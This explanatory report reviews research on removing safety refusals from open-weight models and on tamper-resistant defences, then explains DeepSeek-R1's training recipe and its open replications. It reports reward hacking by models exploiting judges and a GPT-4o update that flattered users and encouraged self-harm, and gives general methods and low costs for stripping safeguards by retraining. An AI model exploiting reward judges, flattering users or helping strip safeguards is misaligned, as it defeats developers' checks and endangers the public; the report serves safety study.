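Most of these models were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on two larger ones gave similar results. Training on harmless material also raised the scores somewhat, so a company that adapts a model for its own work can weaken the refusals by accident. Users have also deliberately fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers sometimes supply a separate filter with the weights, but a user can leave it switched off.

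### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, before safety training starts. Safety training changes how the model uses that knowledge far more than it changes the knowledge itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, cites an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around existing abilities. Removing the wrapper takes little work because nobody has to teach the model anything.

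*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that standard safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal. If the answer opens some other way, the safety training has much less influence on the rest.

Researchers have since extended the effect further into a model's answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested safety training that proceeds in stages and found that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly on average as a standard method. This made the models harder to manipulate through the opening words. It helps less against someone who can change the weights because, as Casper and colleagues point out, enough further training on enough data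 can undo any model's safeguards.

### Two things a developer can't take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month according to Casper and colleagues. If someone finds a weakness in that model's safety training, OpenAI cannot fix it in the copies people already have.

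The finding that refusals are easy to remove is also permanent, and it carries over from one model to the next. Hossain and colleagues succeeded with the same kinds of tampering on models from three families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. A developer who releases a new model has to assume that people will try everything that worked on earlier ones. Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because a better defence protects only later models, while a better attack may work on every model already released.

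### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a two-stage method called TAR. The first stage pushes the model's internal signals towards random values when it processes hazardous text, and tries to leave its processing of other text unchanged. The second stage simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the hazardous knowledge stays suppressed after an attack.

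Researchers usually measure attacks of this kind in steps, where each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. TAR's developers tested it against 28 variants of these attacks and claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They called progress on tamper resistance "tractable".

Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed that such claims had been too optimistic. They ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, no better than guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the repeated runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's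 score before it was protected.

The original figures fell within the range of the new results, which varied because chance affects each training run. But an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so the best of several attempts matters more than a typical one. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with a second defence, RepNoise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after further training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In some of the repeated tests, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

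TAR also damaged the model, whose score on a set of school maths problems fell from 74% to 5%. The model often produced nonsense in reply to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues suggested that developers should claim less and say exactly which attacks they have tested against. They compared such claims to the ratings for safes, one of which certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

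Other defences have not done much better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four of the seven barely changed the average score for harmful answers on two of the models. Defences did better against a weakened attack, and one cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. They may therefore stop a low-effort attack, or reduce the damage when a company retrains a model for innocent reasons. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers had confirmed resistance to determined attackers for several hundred training steps at most, although developers of defences often report thousands or tens of thousands.

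### Leaving the knowledge out

If safety training fails because the model still has the knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They checked every document against a list of technical terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. The strictest version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, sent the rest to a small AI classifier that could restore harmless documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

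The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, in which a model could not compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly weakened the other safeguards in the comparison.

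However, a filtered model can still use a missing fact if someone supplies it, for example through a web search. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles the processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. It does not reliably prevent toxic language, perhaps because producing such language doesn't require rare facts.

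Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, but they expect suitable data to be the greater obstacle. The research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. Nobody has measured how much the need for suitable data would slow an attacker.

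Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from words. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filter became more effective as the models grew. Filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as unfiltered ones did at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 even for the largest models. This assumes that the attacker has the sequences, so the study doesn't show how much a lack of data would hinder an attacker.

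It is unclear how well filtering would protect much larger models. In the protein models, undoing the filter took a larger share of the original training data as model size increased. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters single tokens instead of whole documents, found the opposite trend in language models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, so a small difference in the trend could determine whether a hobbyist could afford to undo a filter or only a company could.

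The most encouraging result of 2026 is in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which combined filtering with active suppression. At intervals during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one trained with filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, undoing it would still cost no more than a few thousand dollars in computing, which would discourage some people but not a well-funded group.

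### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't make its safeguards last can still test what the model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss-120b in two ways, first to stop refusing and then to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They published only a general account of their methods and did not release the altered weights.

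Retraining cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. Extra training in biology also raised its scores on many tests, although it still fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three, and it was worse at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field.

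OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn plenty about a subject from half the data. But it does show that readers can't tell much about what a model has learned from a developer's statement that it "filtered" the data.

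The gpt-oss study is more informative than a test of refusals, but it can't establish the worst case. OpenAI's researchers could test only the methods they had in 2025, and people can apply better ones to the same weights for as long as copies exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models among the key gaps in the evidence.

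### Total risk or added risk?

Casper and colleagues argue that developers must test an open-weight model under tampering to judge its real risks. By extension, they should assess the model as if it had no safety training, since its refusals protect only against people who make no effort to remove them. Few developers seem to do so. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published tests of this kind from before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public sign that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed.

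Others care more about how much a release adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues call this differential harm, and they gave it extra weight because OpenAI could not intervene after the release. They found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The retrained version did somewhat better overall than other open-weight models. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, for example, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities available to the public, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

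That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not the others. It also covers only the models available in August 2025. A developer that bases release decisions on added risk has to repeat the comparison for each release and include what attackers could get out of the older models.

OpenAI combined the two approaches. It removed the refusals from gpt-oss, checked the modified model against a fixed risk level and then compared it with other models. The approaches conflict only when a model would be dangerous without its refusals but an equally dangerous one is already available. An absolute limit would then rule out the release, while a test of added risk might allow it. OpenAI did not have to choose, because by its own assessment gpt-oss stayed below the limit. The first open-weight model to exceed such a limit would fail both tests, since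 nobody could yet download anything comparable.

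## How does the DeepSeek-R1 training recipe work?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and described much of the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September, with a long supplement on data, settings and costs.

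The main finding is that a large pretrained model can learn to reason at length without first studying examples of good reasoning. The training needs hard problems, an automatic check of the model's final answers and a lot of computing power.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero from V3-Base, its own pretrained model with 671 billion weights. The company skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, because it suspected that human examples would limit the approaches the model tried. Written solutions often leave out the moments when the writer checks a step or abandons a bad idea.

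Every training problem came with the same short instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the final answer between another. A program then gave two equally weighted rewards, one for following this format and one for a correct answer. In maths, the answer reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that maths and code suit this kind of training because their answers can be verified, whereas preferences about chatbot text are subjective. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

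This reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek could have trained a second AI model to judge the reasoning, but found that in long training runs the first model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. A model has fewer mistakes to exploit when its answers are checked against a key.

At each of 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek took 32 problems, collected 16 answers to each and adjusted the weights, using about 5.3 million answers in total. The reasoning traces grew longer as training went on, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain part of the change in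 how the model reasoned.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A reward measures how good an answer was, but an algorithm has to turn it into changes to the model's weights. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had published in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). GRPO takes a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

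In the R1 paper's version, training adjusts the weights to make the quantity *J* as large as possible:

```
J(θ) = E[ (1/G) · Σ_i ( min( ρ_i·A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i ) − β·D_i ) ]

ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q)

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

D_i = π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) − log( π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) ) − 1
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `θ` | the model's weights, which training changes |
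| `q` | a problem from the training set |
| `G` | the number of answers in the group (16 for R1-Zero) |
| `o_i` | answer number *i*, including its reasoning trace |
| `Σ_i` | the sum over all the answers in the group |
| `E` | the average over many problems and groups of answers |
| `π_θ` | the model with its current weights; `π_θ(o_i \| q)` is the probability that it gives answer `o_i` to problem `q` |
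| `π_old` | the slightly older version of the model that wrote the answers |
| `π_ref` | a reference version of the model, which the current one should not stray too far from |
| `ρ_i` | how many times as likely answer *i* is now as when the model wrote it |
| `r_i` | the reward for answer *i* |
| `A_i` | the advantage, meaning how far the reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations |
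| `ε` | the setting that limits how much a single batch of answers can change the model |
| `β` | the weight of the penalty for straying from the reference model |
| `D_i` | an estimate of how far the current model has strayed, based on answer *i* |

The function "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. If ε is 0.2, making a correct answer more likely raises *J* only until the answer is 20% more likely than before, so training on that answer then stops pushing its probability up. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit that lets a probability rise to eleven times its previous value. It reported that lower values prevented the model from learning from many tokens and that higher ones could make training unstable.

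The penalty `D_i` is zero when the current model and the reference model are equally likely to give an answer, and grows as their probabilities move apart. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight to just 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore move far from its starting model over thousands of steps.

For example, suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The correct answers get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. (If all eight follow the required format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.) The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

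√[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The push on each wrong answer is weaker because there are more of them. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also discourages sensible steps in a wrong solution. Over many groups, steps that often lead to correct answers should still become more likely.

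A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers are correct. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65. If all eight were correct or all were wrong, the model would learn nothing from the comparison, and the formula would divide zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) avoids the division by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses only groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

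### Why GRPO needs no value model

An algorithm needs an estimate of the expected reward to determine whether an answer did better or worse than usual. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets this estimate from a value model, a second neural network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the main model, so it uses a lot of memory and computing power.

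A network that predicts the reward is also hard to train for long reasoning. The reward arrives only at the end, and the model may correct an early mistake later, so a partial answer reveals little about the final result. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In the example, the eight attempts give an estimated success rate of about a quarter, so nobody has to train another network to predict it.

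GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly practical. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on maths problems with a model of 16 billion weights. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. A team that uses GRPO avoids that tuning and doesn't need a value model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at maths but unpleasant to use. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did poorly on tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

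1. DeepSeek prepared several thousand example traces, which it called cold-start data. R1-Zero generated solutions, and the team kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some in a conversational style, another DeepSeek model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples.
2. The model went through reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for the share of words in its trace that were in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered programming scores, but it kept the traces readable.
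3. DeepSeek had the new model write several answers to each problem and kept only correct ones, a technique known as rejection sampling. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others, on tasks such as writing and translation, and used them all for another round of fine-tuning.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the automatic checks with two reward models, one that scored helpfulness and one that scored safety. The round lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400.

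DeepSeek limited the reward models to 400 steps because of reward hacking. In one experiment, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the trained model got worse at competitive programming. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, suggests that rewards from such models become practical only once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

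The same survey describes stage three as fine-tuning the model from stage two, but according to the Nature supplement, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base for that stage too. In that case, the stage-two model's abilities carried over only through the examples it generated. Anyone following the recipe would have to determine which model to fine-tune before starting.

### Results

DeepSeek tracked progress mainly with the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. The table also shows each model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and its result on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often an AI judge rates a model's answers to ordinary requests above a comparison model's.

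| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base, before reinforcement learning | 15.6% | not given | not given |
| V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model | 39.2% | 1134 | 70.0% |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |
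| OpenAI's o1 | 79.2% | 2061 | not given |

DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Using R1-Zero's most common answer from repeated attempts at each AIME problem raised its score to 86.7%.

R1-Zero, the simple first experiment, was already almost as good at maths as R1. The four stages added only two points on AIME but made the model far better at everyday requests. They also lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 75.8% for R1-Zero to 71.5% for R1.

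The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% somewhat exaggerates what reinforcement learning contributed, because V3-Base had not been trained to answer questions. V3, which started from the same pretrained model and went through more conventional training, reached 39.2%, still almost 39 points below 77.9%.

Some of the contest problems could also have been in the pretraining data. DeepSeek removed text that matched test questions but acknowledges that this method can't catch paraphrases. The 2025 contest is a better test because it took place after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of its problems and o1 solved 80%, so memorised answers can't explain most of the result.

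V3-Base may also have learned ways of reasoning from other models, since DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages in its pretraining data. To check whether the method depended on this, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, the month before OpenAI launched o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The method therefore works without o1's outputs, although the score was far below R1's.

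The starting model matters a great deal. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models improved substantially. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model seems to be an exception, perhaps because its developers had specialised it for maths.

### What $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1 at $294,000. That total consists of $202,000 for training R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for training R1 itself. It is based on 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per Nvidia H800 chip. DeepSeek used 512 of these chips at once, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1.

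The largest cost missing from the $294,000 figure is that of training V3-Base, which The Daily Star's *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model* puts at roughly $6 million, about twenty times the cost of the R1 stage. The figure also leaves out salaries and the trials before the final runs, including experiments on older chips with a model of 30 billion weights. As with GPT-3, the cost of the successful run is a poor guide to the cost of developing the method.

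Someone who follows the recipe can avoid many of these costs, though. A newcomer could start from the pretrained model V3, whose weights DeepSeek released for free in December 2024, and would not have to repeat all of DeepSeek's trials. A reasonable estimate of the computing cost of one successful attempt is then a few hundred thousand dollars, but a first attempt may fail.

### What DeepSeek disclosed and withheld

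| Part of the work | What DeepSeek made public |
|---|---|
| Weights | R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs |
| Algorithm | the full formula |
| Rewards | the rules for the automatic checks and a description of the two reward models |
| Order of the stages | yes |
| Settings | few at first, many more in the Nature version |
| Failed attempts | two methods that did not work, and the trouble with small models |
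| Training data | the number and types of problems, with samples, but not the full set |
| Code | software for running the model, but not for training it |

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a review of early attempts to replicate the model, found that DeepSeek had released neither its training data nor its settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Nature version of DeepSeek's R1 paper gave many of these settings, such as how large each weight adjustment was and how many answers the model wrote per problem. According to The Daily Star, DeepSeek also clarified its training data during peer review.

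The published account still has gaps. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or about 333,000 problems, which DeepSeek says amounted to 1.6 passes through its training set. That implies a set of about 208,000 problems, but the reasoning problems DeepSeek lists add up to fewer than 90,000. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a critical review of the Nature paper. The review also objects that the disclosure of the training data is opaque and that the work is difficult to reproduce.

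DeepSeek's description of its failed attempts may be more useful to a competitor than some of the missing settings. DeepSeek had tried rewarding each step of a solution separately, but found it hard to define a step, to tell whether one was correct and to prevent reward hacking. It had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and helped computers master the board game Go. Text allows vastly more continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a value model good enough to guide the search. It cautioned that others might still get these methods to work, but a team that reads the account can try the simpler method first.

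### Why a short method spreads easily

The core of the recipe fits on a page and consists of a formula, a check that gives 1 or 0, and an instruction to keep the reasoning separate from the answer. A reader who understands these can explain them to a colleague without the paper, so deleting every copy of the paper would do little to undo the recipe's spread.

Others can also replace most of what DeepSeek withheld. They don't need its maths problems, because any problem with a known answer will do, and they can write their own training software from the formula. They can then use public tests such as AIME to check whether their version works. By contrast, a method that relied on a secret collection of expert solutions would be of little use to anyone without the collection.

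Researchers soon applied the same ideas to other tasks. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (March 2025) describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model to repair software. A simple program set the reward by comparing the model's changes with the ones programmers had made, and the model solved 41.0% of a set of real software problems. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reports that by September researchers were trying to use R1's methods to improve existing models and to extend them beyond maths and code. By then, several groups had tried to replicate R1, and some had proposed corrections to GRPO.

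Understanding the recipe is much easier than running it at DeepSeek's scale. The Nature supplement describes software that keeps hundreds of chips busy while the model writes answers, programs check them and training updates the weights. A team that reads the description still has to build the software and find out why it stalls. The recipe also works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek had no reliable check for tasks such as long-form writing, so it still relied on examples and a short period of training with reward models.

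## What did the open replications of DeepSeek-R1 reproduce?

Within two months of R1's release, outside teams had matched a result DeepSeek got with a mid-sized model, but they had not matched R1 itself. DeepSeek had applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's open-weight pretrained model with 32 billion weights, and the resulting model scored 47% on the maths contest AIME 2024. R1-Zero scored 77.9%, but it started from a model about twenty times as large. Most outside teams used Qwen models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so the 47% is the fairer comparison.

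### The projects

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had put TinyZero online by 24 January 2025, within days of the R1 paper. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on puzzles such as Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to correct its own attempts. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost at less than $30. For SimpleRL, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a 7-billion-weight model on 8,000 maths problems.

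Two larger projects started from Qwen2.5-32B, as DeepSeek's own run had. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, and *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and several universities, reported 50%.

DeepScaleR was a replication in a weaker sense, because its team started from a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score from 28.9% to 43.1%. This showed that the method could improve such a model further, but not that it would have worked without R1.

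Hugging Face's Open-R1 had the most complete plan, which was to fine-tune smaller models on R1's reasoning traces, then repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally take a pretrained model through the full sequence of stages. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the replications about 100 days after R1's release. The Open-R1 score they list comes from fine-tuning on traces, and their table of reinforcement-learning results has no entry for Open-R1.

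| Project | Date | Team | Starting model | Scale of training | AIME 2024 | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | January 2025 | UC Berkeley | Qwen2.5-3B | under $30 of computing | none (puzzles only) | code |
| SimpleRL | early 2025 | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems | 36.7% | code |
| DeepScaleR | early 2025 | Agentica Project | DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 problems | 43.1% | code, data, weights |
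| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | StepFun, Tsinghua University | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems, 1,200 steps | 48.1% | code, settings, data, weights |
| DAPO | March 2025 | ByteDance, Tsinghua University, University of Hong Kong | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | 50% | code, data |
| Oat-Zero | March 2025 | Sea AI Lab and two Singapore universities | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 hours on eight A100 chips | 43.3% | code, weights |
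| Open-R1 | from January 2025 | Hugging Face | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | a set of 220,000 problems with R1's traces | 36.7%, from fine-tuning only | code, data |

The amounts of computing are hard to compare because the teams measured them differently. Oat-Zero's 27 hours on eight chips come to 216 chip-hours, or about $430 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its chips. Hu and colleagues report that they needed a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's run on the same model, but the amount of work in a step varies. Each of their steps used 64 answers to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 answers, while a step of R1-Zero's training used 512. Their 1,200 steps used almost 10 million answers, more than DeepSeek collected for R1-Zero.

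Small differences in the scores don't mean much either. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gap between 47% and 48.1% is about a third of one problem. Zhang and colleagues report that a later method, VAPO, made a clearer advance, reaching 60.4% from the same starting model.

### How the teams filled the gaps

Without DeepSeek's undisclosed data and settings, the DAPO team scored only 30% when it ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, 17 points below DeepSeek. Other groups had similar trouble, and *DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek may have omitted details essential to reproducing its results. The team then raised its score to 50% by adding one change at a time.

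Every team first had to find problems whose answers a program could check. Hu and colleagues removed proofs and multiple-choice questions. The DAPO team rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number and the checking program didn't have to interpret formulas. If the original answer was (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, for example, the new version asked for *a* + *b* + *c*.

The problems also had to be of the right difficulty, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. Ji and colleagues tested three sets of problems on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which at first earned average rewards of 0.58, 0.50 and 0.17 on them. It improved most on the easiest set, which it could already solve some of the time. Harder problems became useful once its progress had levelled off. Similarly, after 1,100 steps, Hu and colleagues trained their model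 for another 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

Even with well-chosen problems, some groups of answers are unanimous, and more become so as the model improves. DAPO therefore had the model answer extra problems and discarded the unanimous groups until each batch was full of useful ones. This raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain, but it was the last change made and might have helped less without the others.

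The team also found that the model's answers to a problem soon became nearly identical, which left the model little to learn from. The team blamed the limit on how much one batch can change a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The model can therefore settle on familiar choices before it has explored unusual ones. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 made the answers more varied.

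Long answers caused another problem, because an answer that reached the maximum length was cut off and the checker marked it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. When the DAPO team stopped training on these unfinished answers, the score rose from 30% to 36%. The team later added a mild penalty that grew as an answer approached the limit. The DeepScaleR team started with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and raised it to 16,000 and then 24,000, and the score improved each time.

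Hu and colleagues removed parts of the recipe. They used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO was meant to replace, rewarded only correct answers, and dropped the penalty for straying from the starting model. The model soon learned to follow the required format without a separate reward for it. Their result suggests that neither GRPO nor the format reward is essential. Careful data selection and a large number of attempts seem to matter more.

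### A bias towards long wrong answers

The Oat-Zero model comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, who found that GRPO itself encourages long wrong answers. In practice, training software applies the algorithm to one token at a time and then averages over the tokens in each answer. The longer the answer, the weaker the push on each token. Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes two of the divisions:

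```
GRPO:       w_i = (r_i − mean) / (std · |o_i|)
Dr. GRPO:   w_i = (r_i − mean) / L
```

Here `w_i` is the push on each token of answer *i*, `|o_i|` is the number of tokens in the answer, and `L` is a constant, such as the maximum length. The other symbols mean the same as in DeepSeek's formula.

In the earlier example of eight answers, two of them correct, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If a wrong answer has 100 tokens, the push against each token is 0.0058. If it has 1,000 tokens, the push is 0.00058. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Among correct answers, it encourages each token of a short answer more.

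Removing the division by the standard deviation corrects a second bias. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers to a problem are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard problems extra weight.

In a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that GRPO lengthens wrong answers. This bias may explain some of the steady growth in the length of the original R1-Zero's traces during training, which many readers took as a sign that the model was learning to think harder.

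The same bias had already spread through shared software. Liu and colleagues found it in the PPO code of three widely used training libraries, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and in the code for SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero. It was there before DeepSeek published GRPO. Researchers who built on these libraries got a working method quickly, but they probably didn't notice that it contained a mistake.

Researchers have not yet settled on the best correction. DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group of answers, so long answers count for more. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, also stopped dividing by length at first because they wanted their model to write longer traces. They restored the division for the later stages when the traces became too long and repetitive.

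### Did the training teach anything new?

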